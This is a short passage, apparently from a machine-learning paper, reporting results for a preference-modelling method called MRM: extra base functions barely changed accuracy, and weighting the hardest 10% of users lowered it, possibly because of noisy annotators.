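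Two other results suggest limits on what MRM can do about missing preferences. Accuracy rose slightly from one base function to two and hardly changed with more, so the experiments provide no evidence that MRM used the extra functions to represent rare tastes. Concentrating on the hardest 10% of users in each batch, instead of the hardest half, lowered accuracy overall and for the worst-predicted users, possibly because many users with the highest losses give answers that are mostly noise. Repeated pairs could be used to identify some of these users before training, so that the extra weight goes to people like B.
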